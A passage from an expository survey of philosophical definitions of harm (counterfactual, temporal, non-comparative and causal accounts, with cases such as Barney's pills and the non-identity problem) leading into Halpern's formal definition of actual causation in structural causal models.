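| What you hit | Winnings | Winnings otherwise | Harm according to the account |
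|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $200 |
| Board 2 | $100 | $0 | −$100, a benefit |

Hitting board 1 would harm you and hitting board 2 would benefit you, yet you have no reason to aim for board 2. A defender might say that if you had not hit board 1, you might have hit the ring or missed altogether. Hitting board 1 would then be neither harmful nor beneficial, but hitting board 2 would still benefit you, so the conflict remains.

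Comparing only deliberate actions does not help either. Carlson adds a third board worth $2,000 and a fourth worth nothing, and supposes that you would have aimed for the third if you had not hit the first, and for the fourth if you had not hit the second. The verdicts are the same as before. In another of his versions, you make no choice, and a machine tosses one of two coins. The first coin pays you $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails, while the second costs you $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. If a coin lands tails, the natural alternative is that the same coin lands heads, so winning $1,000 counts as a harm and losing $1,000 as a benefit.

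If we count every option except the best as harmful, then winning second prize in a huge lottery harms you. Carlson also asks why we should not instead count only the worst option as harmful, which is more plausible when most of the options are good. Another proposal is that acts harm people only relative to an alternative. This correctly implies that hitting board 1 *rather than board 2* benefits you. But as Bradley argued, almost any act is then harmful relative to one alternative and beneficial relative to another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming.

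A defender could advise you to look at the winnings and ignore the labels "harm" and "benefit". This is good advice in the darts example, but accepting it means giving up one of Bradley's tests, that harm should be worth caring about when people deliberate about their own interests.

The conflict arises because the account compares each option with a different alternative. It disappears if we compare every option with the same level of well-being, *b*. An option that benefits you then leaves you above *b* and one that harms you leaves you below it, so a beneficial option is always better than a harmful one. If *b* is winning nothing, board 1 benefits you by $1,000 and board 2 by $100. We still have to choose *b*, and the golf clubs and the doctor seem to require different choices. We want to compare Robin with how he would fare without a present, but the patient with how he would fare if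 treated.

### What a person is due

Immerman's baseline, in which the agent does nothing to the person, gives the right answer for Robin, who would have had no clubs if Batman had done nothing to him. But it also wrongly implies that the doctor did no harm, since the patient would have gone untreated if the doctor had done nothing. Using what people can normally expect as the baseline gives the right verdict in both cases, because patients normally get treatment and people don't normally get golf clubs from Batman. But if "normally" means "usually", a hospital that neglects all its patients does not harm them, because neglect is what they can expect there. To avoid this, we have to say that the patients *should* have been able to expect better.

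The philosopher Joseph Raz includes this "should" in his definition of harm. As Tahzib explains, Raz holds that you harm someone if you fail in a duty to them, even a duty to improve their situation, because they end up worse off than they should be. Batman doesn't owe Robin golf clubs, so he doesn't harm Robin by keeping them. The doctor owes the patient treatment and the woman owes her neighbour the watering she promised, so both do harm by not providing it. If Batman had promised Robin the clubs, keeping them would be harmful too, which seems right.

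A definition that relies only on duties leaves out earthquakes and justified self-defence, which harm people without breaching any duty. One could handle these cases separately and use duties only for omissions, much as Klocksiem does, but then harm can't explain why those omissions are wrong. Suppose the doctor should have treated the patient because failing to do so would harm him. If it would harm him only because the doctor had a duty to treat him, the explanation is circular. If the duty has another source, such as the doctor's having accepted him as a patient, that source already explains why the omission is wrong.

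The same problem affects Mill's harm principle. Raz argues that governments have a duty to provide citizens with valuable ways to live, and so harm them by failing to. The principle then allows even the arts funding and gambling taxes that its supporters use it to oppose. Tahzib notes that, unless we limit which moral theories may supply the duties, a theocrat could defend an inquisition in the same way, by claiming a duty to protect people from damnation. He accepts that harm, understood this way, explains little or nothing about our rights, and suspects that political philosophers would do better to argue about theories of justice directly.

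The reasoning is not circular if the standard comes from somewhere other than the moral question at issue. A hospital's written protocol can specify what treatment a patient should get without mentioning harm, and falling short of it could then help explain why the doctor acted wrongly. But a protocol can set too low a standard, and correcting it by asking what patients are morally owed makes the reasoning circular again. The same choice arises for the defaults in the two formal definitions.

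## Harming as causing a bad state

Some philosophers start with the victim's condition, such as a broken leg or lost sight, and ask what caused it. We never have to ask this to apply the counterfactual comparative account. On their approach, Knight harmed Phil by causing him pain, even though Knight would otherwise have dismembered him.

Gardner's *What is Harming?* uses two terms from Victor Tadros to separate the questions such a theory has to answer. The *currency* of harm is whatever a harm damages, which Gardner takes to be only well-being. If someone scratches your car door and nobody ever notices, they may have wronged you, but on this view they have not harmed you. The *measure* of harm is the relation between the event and the damage. It specifies whether you must be worse off than you were, would have been or should have been, and whether the event must cause the damage. Accounts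 that start from the victim's condition differ mainly over the measure.

### Worse off than before

On the simplest temporal account, an event harms a person if and only if they are worse off after it than before. This account does not require the event to have anything to do with the change, and Gardner doubts that anyone would endorse it. If a patient with a worsening illness takes a drug that slows her decline, she is worse off afterwards than before, but the drug has helped her. The obvious fix is to require that the event *cause* the person to become worse off. Gardner reads Stephen Perry and Rabenberg as combining a comparison over time with such a causal requirement.

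The repaired account handles both of the problems that Bradley considered most serious well. Knight harms Phil by choking him, because Phil was not in pain before. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because Robin had no clubs to begin with. In one of Rabenberg's cases, Jim breaks a man's arm just when Joe would otherwise have torn it off. The arm is worse than it was, so Jim has harmed the man, even if the man should be somewhat glad that Jim acted first.

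The account has more trouble with people who were about to get better. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy, Bamm-Bamm, who is recovering from a long illness. His mother has Münchausen syndrome by proxy, a disorder that leads carers to make or keep someone ill, and she gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. Suppose his well-being was 40 during the illness and would have risen to 80, but the drug keeps it at 40. He is no worse off than before, so the temporal account implies that his mother did not harm him.

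Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that such a person does become worse off in one respect, since his chances of improving have fallen. Rabenberg gives three reasons for rejecting this. First, it would make every prevented benefit a harm. Second, it would make the chance of improvement a component of well-being, but someone who is already as well off as possible has no such chance and lacks nothing. Third, people want the components of well-being for their own sake, but they want a chance of recovery for the sake of recovering. The first reason seems the most damaging. Robin's chances of improving also fall when Batman decides not to give him the golf clubs, so Thomson's suggestion would count that decision as a harm.

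### Losses and missed gains

Matthew Hanser thinks that suffering harm consists in undergoing a certain kind of event, rather than in being in a certain state. His account begins with "basic goods" such as sight and intelligence, which make possible many of the things that go into a reasonably happy life. He then defines harms in levels:

- You suffer a level-1 harm when you lose some amount of a basic good.
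- You suffer a level-2 harm when something prevents you from gaining some amount of a basic good.
- You suffer a level-3 harm when something prevents the prevention of a level-1 harm. For example, a bystander is about to stop an attacker from breaking your arm, and someone holds the bystander back.

The levels continue without limit. Bamm-Bamm suffers a level-2 harm, because the drug prevents him from regaining his health. Robin probably suffers none, since golf clubs are hardly a basic good.

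This restriction does not help when the missed gain is in a basic good but the person is already doing well. Rabenberg imagines that Bob, who is healthy, has taken a pill that will give him the exceptional health of a champion bodybuilder unless the room gets warmer in the next minute. Someone turns up the heating, and the pill has no effect. On Hanser's account this harms Bob, but Rabenberg thinks it does not, or at least not with respect to his health. He contrasts it with a case where Bob has a cold that will clear up today unless a warmer room keeps the germs alive until tomorrow. In that case, turning up the heating does seem to harm Bob, although his cold gets no worse.

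Rabenberg attributes the difference to Bob's initial health, which is poor in one case and good in the other. He concludes that a person can suffer harm in at least two ways. She can become worse off in some respect than before, or she can miss an improvement in some respect and stay poorly off in that respect as a result. The second way covers Bamm-Bamm and the cold but not the bodybuilder. It also implies that if two drugs would each help a patient while leaving her poorly off, someone who gives her the weaker one harms her. Rabenberg welcomes this result. But the principle requires a line between being poorly off and being well off, so a tiny difference in the weaker drug's effect could determine whether giving it was harmful.

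He also objects that Hanser's account counts too many harms. Someone who suffers a level-100 harm would be the victim of 50 harms, one for each even-numbered level, even though a complicated chain of preventions has deprived them of only one benefit.

Death is a further difficulty. Hanser assumes that the dead have no level of well-being, so death cannot leave anyone worse off than before. He says instead that a person who dies loses their "vital" powers. Rabenberg replies that you can lose only what you can exist without, and nobody exists without those powers. Hanser could stop using the word "lose" and say that death destroys the powers along with their owner. But it would then be less clear how death resembles losing one's sight, since a person who goes blind still exists.

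### Bad states without a comparison

Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin define harm without comparing the person's condition to any other. For Harman, to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state, regardless of how they were doing before. For Shiffrin, a harm is a condition that clashes seriously with the person's will or is deeply alien to it.

In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, whom he can neither visit nor contact. He flies over the island and drops gold ingots, trying not to hit anyone, but one breaks a man's arm. The islanders were already comfortable, and the injured man now has a fortune in gold, so he may well be better off overall. Shiffrin holds that the donor has nevertheless harmed him and is accountable for it. She contrasts the donor with a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while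 pulling her out of a river. Saving someone from a greater harm can justify causing a smaller one, but making a comfortable person richer does not, at least without their consent.

The example is good evidence that a benefit does not cancel a harm. It is weaker evidence that harm involves no comparison, because the islander's arm is worse than it was before and worse than it would have been if the ingot had missed.

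Rabenberg objects in several ways to tying harm to the will. If you break an unconscious person's arm and restore it before they wake up, you harm them without interfering with anything they want. A defender can reply that the person would have objected if able. But Rabenberg also imagines someone so depressed that he has no wishes, even potential ones, and breaking this man's arm still harms him. Conversely, a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud puts her in a condition that clashes with her will, but this does not seem to harm her.

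One can avoid these objections by replacing the will with a list of the components of well-being and an acceptable level for each. Someone is then in a bad state if they fall below the acceptable level for any component, and the levels may vary with a person's stage of life or projects. People trying to solve a different problem, about future generations, are drawn to this version.

### People who would not otherwise exist

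Many choices affect who comes into existence, such as the choice of whom to have a child with and when. In *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect*, Bontly calls this a "non-identity effect". The non-identity *problem* arises when a choice seems wrong because of what it does to a person who would never have existed if the choice had been different.

*Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem* (Carlson and Johansson 2019) presents a version of Derek Parfit's main example. A community must choose between two energy policies, Risky and Safe. Risky will make the standard of living slightly higher for two centuries but carries a considerable risk of a later catastrophe. The community chooses Risky, and two hundred years later a catastrophe kills thousands of people. Their lives were worth living, though much worse than the lives people would have had under Safe.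 But those would have been entirely different people, because over two centuries the policy changes who is born.

Choosing Risky seems wrong, but it is hard to say whom it made worse off. The victims were not better off before the choice, since they did not exist, and they would not have been better off under Safe, since they would never have existed. According to the *person-affecting view*, an action can be wrong only if it affects someone for the worse. Parfit thought solving the problem would require giving up this view.

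Non-comparative accounts seem able to keep it. Suppose the catastrophe also leaves some survivors in chronic pain. Chronic pain is a bad state, and the choice of Risky is one of its causes, so on these accounts the choice harmed the survivors, regardless of how they would otherwise have fared.

However, every life contains some pain, so the same reasoning seems to imply that parents harm every child they have. Shiffrin comes close to accepting this. A child, like the islander, receives great benefits along with some injuries, and nobody could have asked for the child's consent.

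Non-comparative accounts also miss harms that leave a person well off. Suppose someone wins $10 million and a thief takes half of it. She still has $5 million and is not in a bad state by any ordinary standard, but the thief has surely harmed her. Calling the theft a wrong rather than a harm does not help much, because she would have lost just as much if a fire had destroyed that money. Rabenberg discusses Hanser's case of a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. Average intelligence is not a bad state, and if the injury also gives her average ambitions, her new state need not conflict with her will either.

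These accounts can also count an act as harmful when it is not. In another of Rabenberg's cases, a magician with little skill gives someone who has lost an arm a new one that often falls asleep and hurts when they raise it above their head. Harman says that in some partial cures, the healer only prevents a worse state and does not cause a bad one. This works for a doctor who relieves some of a patient's symptoms, but not for the magician, who causes the person to be in a new state, having a mediocre arm, that is not a good one.

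Unruh combines the two approaches in a hybrid account, on which a person suffers a harm if and only if they are worse off than before or badly off. The lottery winner is worse off than she was before the theft, and Bamm-Bamm is badly off, so both suffer harm. But suppose the thief intercepts half of the prize before it reaches the winner. She is now richer than she has ever been. Unless her claim to the money already counted towards her well-being, she is neither worse off than before nor badly off, so on this account she suffers no harm.

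### Separating the cause from the harm

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg have studied many versions of the causal account of harming. All of them, as Beckers and colleagues explain, have the same two-part form. An event *e* harms a person if and only if there is a state of affairs *s* such that:

1. *e* causes *s*, and
2. *s* is a harm for that person.

The versions differ in the second clause. On the intrinsic-badness version, *s* is a harm if it is bad in itself, as pain is. This has the unwelcome result that killing someone painlessly does not normally harm them, because being dead is not usually thought to be bad in itself.

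On the causal-counterfactual version, *s* is a harm if the person would have been better off had *s* not obtained. Thomson, Robert Northcott and Gardner have defended views of this kind. The comparison is now with a world without the *state*, rather than a world without the event. Batman's heart attack harms him because it causes his death, and he would have had more good years if he had not died then. The cannonball harms nobody because it does not cause his death. Choosing Risky can also count as harming the survivors, since the choice causes their pain and they would have been better off without the pain, so we do not need to compare their lives with never existing.

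Thomson's version adds a requirement about prevention. In her example, a villain throws acid into someone's eyes, and a bystander applies a neutraliser before the acid can blind them completely. The victim is left with dim vision. Thomson thinks that the villain and the bystander both caused the dim vision, but that only the villain did harm, because only the villain also prevented the victim from having good vision. On her account, you harm someone if you cause them to be in one state, by the same means prevent them from being in another, and leave them worse off in some way than they would have been in that other state.

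Rabenberg replies with the case of a dying patient whose left little finger is paralysed and who can take one of two drugs. The first would leave him paraplegic but able to wiggle the finger without pain. The second would cure him completely, except that wiggling the finger would always hurt slightly. At his request, you give him the second. You have caused a state that is worse in one way than a state you prevented, so Thomson's account implies that you harmed him. Rabenberg considers this plainly wrong.

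Simpler causal-counterfactual accounts face similar cases. Johansson and Risberg imagine a sick Batman and a hundred fans queuing to cure him, only one of whom will get to do so. Each of the first 99 has a pill that would make him moderately well off. The last fan's pill would also taste of strawberries, which would make him slightly better off still. The first fan gives him her pill, causing him to be moderately well off. If she had not, the second fan would have given him an identical pill, and so on down the line. He would have been at a different level of well-being only if all of the first 99 fans had held back, and he would then have had the strawberry pill and been better off. These accounts therefore imply that being moderately well off is a harm to Batman, and that the fan who cured him has harmed him.

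### Barney's pills and the Riddler's restraint

Two stories from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, which Beckers and colleagues quote, show the causal-counterfactual account failing in opposite directions.

Barney has a painful disease. On Monday he can take pill A, and on Tuesday he can take pill B. He believes that pill A alone will cure him completely and that taking both will cure him only partially, so he takes pill A on Monday and does not take pill B on Tuesday. In fact, pill A alone cures him partially, and both pills would have cured him completely. If he had not taken pill A on Monday, nothing he did later could have cured him even partially.

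Taking pill A did not harm Barney, since it is the only reason he is any better. But it caused his partial cure, so the first clause holds. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg think that in the closest world where he is not partially cured, Barney takes pill B as well and recovers completely. He would then have been better off, so the second clause counts his partial cure as a harm, and taking pill A counts as harmful. The second clause is too easy to satisfy here, because a good state counts as a harm whenever the closest alternative is better.

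In the other story, the Joker is determined to hurt Batman but has only enough tear gas for one eye, which he sprays. The Riddler is standing by with his own can. He is tempted to spray the other eye, but decides that Batman has had enough. If the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone.

The Joker clearly harms Batman. He causes Batman to have tear gas in exactly one eye, so the first clause again holds. But if Batman had *not* had gas in exactly one eye, it would have been because the Riddler gave in to temptation, and Batman would have been worse off, with gas in both. This time the second clause is too hard to satisfy, so having gas in exactly one eye does not count as a harm.

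| What happened | Without the event | Without the state |
|---|---|---|
| Barney takes pill A and is partially cured | No cure | Full cure |
| The Joker sprays, and Batman has gas in exactly one eye | Gas in neither eye | Gas in both eyes |

The counterfactual comparative account uses the comparison in the middle column and gives the right verdict in both cases. The causal-counterfactual account uses the one in the last column instead, which helps with Batman's heart attack but gives the wrong verdict here.

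A defender might reply that the Joker also causes Batman to have gas in *at least* one eye, and that Batman would have been better off without that. The account requires only one such state, so this is enough for harm. But this reply doesn't help with Barney, because allowing more states can only add to the acts that count as harmful, and taking pill A already counts. To get Barney's case right, the defender has to exclude some states, perhaps by saying that the bad state is Barney's remaining illness, which pill A did not cause.

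### Bontly's contrasts

Thomas Bontly's definition puts contrasts into both clauses. As Carlson and Johansson state it, an action *x* harms a person to some extent if and only if there are an event or state *d* and a contrast *d\** such that:

1. doing *x* rather than *x\** causes *d* rather than *d\**, and
2. *d* makes the person worse off than *d\** would have done.

An action harms a person overall if it harms them to some extent and this harm exceeds any benefit. Bontly defines benefit in a parallel way to harm. If the speaker doesn't name a contrast, the context supplies one from the alternatives we are willing to take seriously.

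This seems to handle both stories. The Joker's spraying rather than not spraying causes gas in one eye rather than neither, which is worse for Batman. Barney's taking pill A rather than nothing causes a partial cure rather than no cure, which is better for him. But Carlson, Johansson and Risberg count Barney's case against this account too, because they compare the partial cure with the full one. The definition allows that comparison if we describe the contrast loosely as "not being partially cured", which is true of someone who has recovered completely as well as someone who is still ill.

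Johansson and Risberg exploit the same looseness with golf clubs. As before, Batman gives Robin a very good set but would otherwise have given him an excellent one. Suppose the very good set contains one club and the excellent set contains two. Giving Robin the very good set rather than nothing causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number, since zero is even. But if he had owned an even number, he would have owned the two excellent clubs and been better off. The gift therefore counts as harmful even when compared with giving him nothing, because "an even number" refers to no clubs in the causal claim and to two clubs in the claim that he would have been better off.

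Bontly's proposed solution to the non-identity problem seems to depend on a similar shift. He considers Mike, a victim of the catastrophe who has had a happy marriage, a rewarding job and a sailboat. Choosing Risky rather than Safe causes the catastrophe to occur rather than not, and Mike would have been better off without the catastrophe, so the choice harms him. Bontly denies that the choice also benefits Mike by causing him to have a sailboat, because under Safe Mike would never have existed and so would not have had a duller life on land. If the choice harms Mike and does not benefit him, the person-affecting view can explain why it was wrong.

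Carlson and Johansson reply that the two halves of this argument use different standards. If "rather than not" means "rather than Mike's living a life without the catastrophe", the choice does not harm him, because he would have had no such life under Safe. If it means only "rather than its not being the case that the catastrophe occurs", the choice does harm him. But in this second sense, the choice also causes Mike to own a sailboat rather than not. In the closest world where he does not own one, he exists and is less happy, so the choice also benefits him. The same is true of his marriage and his job. Since his life is good on the whole, the choice benefits him overall.

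Carlson and Johansson also consider a principle that Bontly mentions without endorsing, on which contrastive causation passes along a chain. Choosing Risky rather than Safe causes the catastrophe rather than its absence, and the catastrophe rather than its absence causes Mike to die early rather than live longer. The principle therefore implies that the choice causes him to die early rather than live longer. But Mike would never have lived under Safe, so they regard this as a counterexample to the principle. In any case, a similar chain through whatever introduced Mike to sailing leads to a benefit.

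The natural repair is to require *d\** to be the same fully described outcome in both clauses. The contrast for Barney is then not being cured, and for Robin it is getting no clubs, so neither is harmed. But the contrast to the catastrophe is then a world without Mike, and Bontly assumes that nobody has a level of well-being in a world where they never exist. The repair therefore removes the proposed solution to the non-identity problem. Whether the gift harms Robin also still depends on which alternative we take seriously. If we compare the very good set with the excellent one instead of with no clubs, the gift is harmful again.

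If harms weigh more heavily than benefits, as Shiffrin's islander case suggests, one could still argue that choosing Risky wrongs Mike even though it benefits him overall. That argument works only under a definition of harm on which he suffers some harm.

### Returning to the past

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a "historical baseline" variant of the causal account, which does not use counterfactuals in the second clause. On this variant, an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before in some respect, not necessarily overall.

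The variant gives the right answer in the cases that are problems for the counterfactual versions. Barney was ill before he took pill A and is now less ill. Batman had no gas in his eyes before the Joker sprayed him. Robin had no clubs beforehand, and the sick Batman was worse off before his fan arrived. Each comparison is with a condition the person was actually in, so there is no need to decide which possible world is closest.

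On this variant, Bamm-Bamm's mother and the thief who intercepts the prize still seem to do no harm. Zhou argues that the supposedly fatal objections to the variant fail, and Zhou's *What it means to suffer harm* also defends the underlying view that suffering harm is coming to be worse off than before. Even so, it is hard to accept that someone who keeps a child ill does not harm him. Each further month of illness makes his life as a whole worse only in comparison with the recovery he would otherwise have made. The variant also cannot explain how choosing Risky harms people merely by bringing them into existence in a bad condition, since they have no earlier condition to compare it with.

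### The undefined word

Zhou takes no view on what causation is, except to assume that simple counterfactual theories of it are false, so that the account does not depend on any particular theory. Zhou needs this assumption because a simple counterfactual theory would imply that the heart attack did not cause Batman's death, since he would have died even without it. Otherwise, Zhou relies on causal judgments that most people share.

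Such judgments are not always available. People disagree about whether forgetting to water plants causes them to die. Thomson thinks that the bystander with the neutraliser caused the victim's dim vision, while others might say that he only prevented blindness. Harman draws a similar distinction for partial cures, and her verdict on the healer depends on it. In all of these cases, who did harm depends on whether the first clause of the causal account holds, but we cannot tell that from the account itself.

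Beckers and colleagues point out that these definitions use the word "cause" without formally defining it. The problem arises in a case much like that of the self-driving car that injures Bob by steering into a fence. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg say that there is no harm in that case on Bontly's account, because the act does not cause the milder injury *rather than* no injury. Beckers and colleagues think the act does, and they cannot reconstruct the others' reasoning because the others never say what causation is.

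## Causal models and the definition of an actual cause

The causal accounts of harm rely on the reader to judge whether one event caused another. Since around 2000, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to replace that judgment with a formal definition. They separate general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about *actual causation*, such as "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer". Definitions of harm need actual causation because they concern whether a particular event harmed a particular person.

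### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, use the example of a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Let A be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If the forest is so dry that either would start a fire, the equation for F is

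F = L ∨ A

where ∨ means "or". If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is F = L ∧ A, where ∧ means "and". The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. We calculate the left side from the right and never the reverse, since lightning can start a fire but a fire does not make lightning strike.

L, A and F are *endogenous* variables, meaning the model has an equation for each of them. The *exogenous* variable U stands for whatever outside the model makes the lightning strike or the arsonist drop the match. U has four possible values, one for each combination of lightning and match, and its actual value is the context. Suppose that in this context the lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match.

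To solve the model, we first compute the variables that depend only on the context, then the variables that depend on those, and so on. Here L = 1 and A = 1, so F = 1. The models in this debate contain no loops, so each context has exactly one solution.

To find out what would have happened without the lightning, we intervene on L. We replace its equation with L = 0, keep the context and the other equations unchanged, and solve again. The wet forest does not burn (F = 0), but the arsonist's match still burns the dry one (F = 1). The notation [L ← 0] F = 0 means that F would be 0 if we set L to 0.

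With this procedure, we no longer have to judge which possible world is closest to ours, but we do have to justify the equations. The equations don't have to hold in every situation. The equation for the dry forest implies only that a match would have started a fire in the conditions that day, not that matches always start fires.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that using a causal model to define causation is not circular, because the equations describe what would happen under various interventions, not which events actually caused which. The equation F = L ∨ A is the same whether or not lightning strikes, but lightning can be an actual cause of the fire only if it strikes.

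### Halpern's definition

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the wet forest, the lightning and the match both pass this test. In the dry forest neither does, just as neither Capone's bullet nor his explosion made a difference to whether Moran died.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. His modified definition applies the but-for test while holding chosen variables at the values they actually had. Beckers and colleagues add contrasts to it, because their definition of harm compares one outcome with another. In their version, X = x *rather than* X = x′ is an actual cause of φ *rather than* φ′, in a model M and context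 u, if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The symbol ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context. So the candidate cause and the effect both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of inside variables, with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] φ′, where φ′ is incompatible with φ. In words, if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, φ′ would have happened instead of φ.
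- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller set of variables would meet the other conditions. This matters when X stands for several variables at once. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

The variables in W, held at their actual values, form the contingency. If W is empty, we hold nothing fixed, and AC2 becomes the ordinary but-for test. Any single event that passes the but-for test is therefore an actual cause, and the definition differs from the test only by adding causes.

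### The heart attack in equations

The model that Beckers and colleagues use for Batman's death has five inside variables. H is 1 if he has a heart attack, and C is 1 if the cannonball comes. S is 1 if his heart stops, K is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and D is 1 if he dies. The context sets H and C to 1. The other equations are:

- S = H
- K = ¬S ∧ C, where ¬ means "not", so the cannonball kills him only if his heart is still beating
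- D = S ∨ K

| | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cannonball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the counterfactual comparison that caused the trouble. Without the heart attack, the cannonball kills Batman, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him, so AC2 lets us hold K at 0. In the third row he then survives. The heart attack and the death both happened, which satisfies AC1, and H is a single variable, which satisfies AC3. The heart attack rather than its absence therefore caused Batman to be dead rather than alive. (The journal article has "alive" and "dead" the wrong way round at this point, but its equations give this result.)

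The same method does not make the cannonball a cause. If we set C to 0, Batman's heart still stops and he dies, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The cannonball would matter only if we set S to 0, which is not its actual value. Pairing the cannonball with the heart attack does not make it part of a cause either. Setting both H and C to 0 saves Batman, but H passes the test alone, so the pair violates AC3.

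S and K are essential to this result. A simpler model would have only H, C and D, with D = H ∨ C. That equation is symmetric in H and C, so no definition that uses only the equations and the actual values could treat the two events differently. Under Halpern's definition, neither event alone would be a cause, but the two together would be, making each "part of a cause". Splitting the death into two routes distinguishes the events by adding the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

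In the dry forest, as in Moran's death, both routes operate, and it seems more appropriate to say that the two events are jointly the cause. Halpern suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. The joint verdict resembles Feit's plural harm, but Feit can find harm to Batman only by counting the cannonball together with the heart attack, whereas the heart attack alone is enough under Halpern's definition.

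### Whether the choice of variables is principled

One might suspect that Beckers and colleagues chose S and K to get the right answer. Halpern's discussion of the dry forest shows that the choice of variables can change which events count as causes. Suppose we add a variable B that is 1 if the arsonist drops a match and lightning does not strike, and write F = L ∨ B. The predictions about the fire stay the same. But if we hold B at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is therefore the only cause, and the match is not even part of one. If we instead add separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both, each event becomes a cause by itself.

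Halpern regards this as a feature. He argues that someone who includes only B cares only whether lightning started the fire. That is hard to accept when we want to know who harmed whom, because an arsonist's lawyer could clear the arsonist by choosing which variables to include. Halpern and Hitchcock think there is an objective fact about which equations are correct once we have chosen suitable variables. But requiring correct equations would not stop the lawyer, because the equation with B is correct too.

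A stricter requirement on variables does better. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) considers only models in which every variable stands for a real property and it makes sense to set the variables to any combination of values. This excludes logically related variables. He adopts the requirement for a theory of counterfactual probabilities and does not claim that every causal model must meet it. But it would exclude B, since "the match fell and there was no lightning" cannot be true while lightning strikes.

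We have to define the variables in the heart attack model carefully for it to pass the same test. Beckers and colleagues first describe S as Batman's having "died of a heart attack", which would make S = 1 with D = 0 a contradiction. They also describe S as his heart stopping, which avoids this. We can similarly take C to be the firing of the cannonball and K to be its doing fatal damage to a living body. The third row of the table then describes a possible case, in which a cannonball is fired at a healthy Batman and misses. So we have a reason to accept S and K and reject B that does not depend on already knowing the verdict we want.

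A more general reason for holding facts fixed is that it isolates one route from a cause to its effect. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, imagine a lender whose decisions depend on an applicant's gender in two ways. Gender affects salary, which affects the decision, and it also affects how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. If we think the lender should be allowed to consider salary but not perceived reliability, we can find the effect of gender through salary alone by changing gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. In the same way, holding K fixed isolates the route from the heart attack to Batman's death. The second formal definition of harm uses such routes directly.

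### Earlier versions and a rival

In the 2001 and 2005 versions, the contingency could include things that never happened. To show that lightning caused the dry forest to burn, we could suppose that the arsonist dropped no match. The lightning and the match then each count as a cause. The definition needed a further condition to avoid counting too many things as causes, and that condition proved hard to get right.

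Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 version. A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second person fires it, or if a third person loads and fires another gun. In the example, the first person loads the gun, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because loading it would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version added a condition to rule this out. The modified definition needs no extra condition, because it does not let us suppose that the second person fired.

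The modified definition also avoids an odd result about elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the older definitions count A's voters but not B's as causes of A's victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the older definitions count B's voters as causes too, because we can now imagine some of A's supporters voting for the third candidate. The modified definition does not. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under his modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so the change only removes causes. He does not claim to have shown that his definition is the right one, and knows of no way to show that convincingly.

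Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, thinks this debate relies too much on examples, since there are many of them and people's intuitions about them conflict. He starts instead from an old idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. By combining six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity, he obtains twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. This gives Halpern's definition some independent support, though Beckers prefers another of the twelve.

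On Beckers's preferred definition, roughly, an event is a cause if it and some other actual facts guarantee the effect along a chain of variables, whatever values the variables off the chain take. Some alternative to the event must also fail to guarantee the effect along any part of that chain. Batman's heart attack is a cause because it guarantees that his heart stops, which guarantees that he dies, whatever the cannonball does. Without the heart attack, nothing on that chain guarantees his death. The cannonball is not a cause, because it kills him only if his heart is still beating, and his heart had stopped.

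The two definitions differ on overdetermination. Lightning guarantees that the dry forest burns whether or not anyone drops a match, so Beckers counts the lightning as a cause by itself, while Halpern counts it as part of a cause. They differ in the same way on Capone's bullet. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's definition so that they have a specific one to work with, but they expect most of their analysis of harm to work with other definitions.

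### When the same equations draw different verdicts

All these definitions face a problem that better equations may not solve. Beckers and colleagues describe two soldiers waiting for an officer to decide whether they should shoot someone. One is loyal and will obey, but the other is an enemy spy who will do the opposite, so the victim dies whatever the officer decides.

Let O be 1 if the officer orders them to shoot, T be 1 if the loyal soldier shoots, and E be 1 if the spy does. The equations are T = O, E = ¬O and D = T ∨ E.

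- Suppose the officer gives the order. The loyal soldier shoots and the spy does not. If we set O to 0 and hold E at 0, nobody shoots and the victim lives. The order is therefore a cause of the death.
- Suppose the officer gives no order. The spy shoots and the loyal soldier does not. If we set O to 1 and hold T at 0, nobody shoots and the victim lives. Withholding the order is therefore also a cause of the death.

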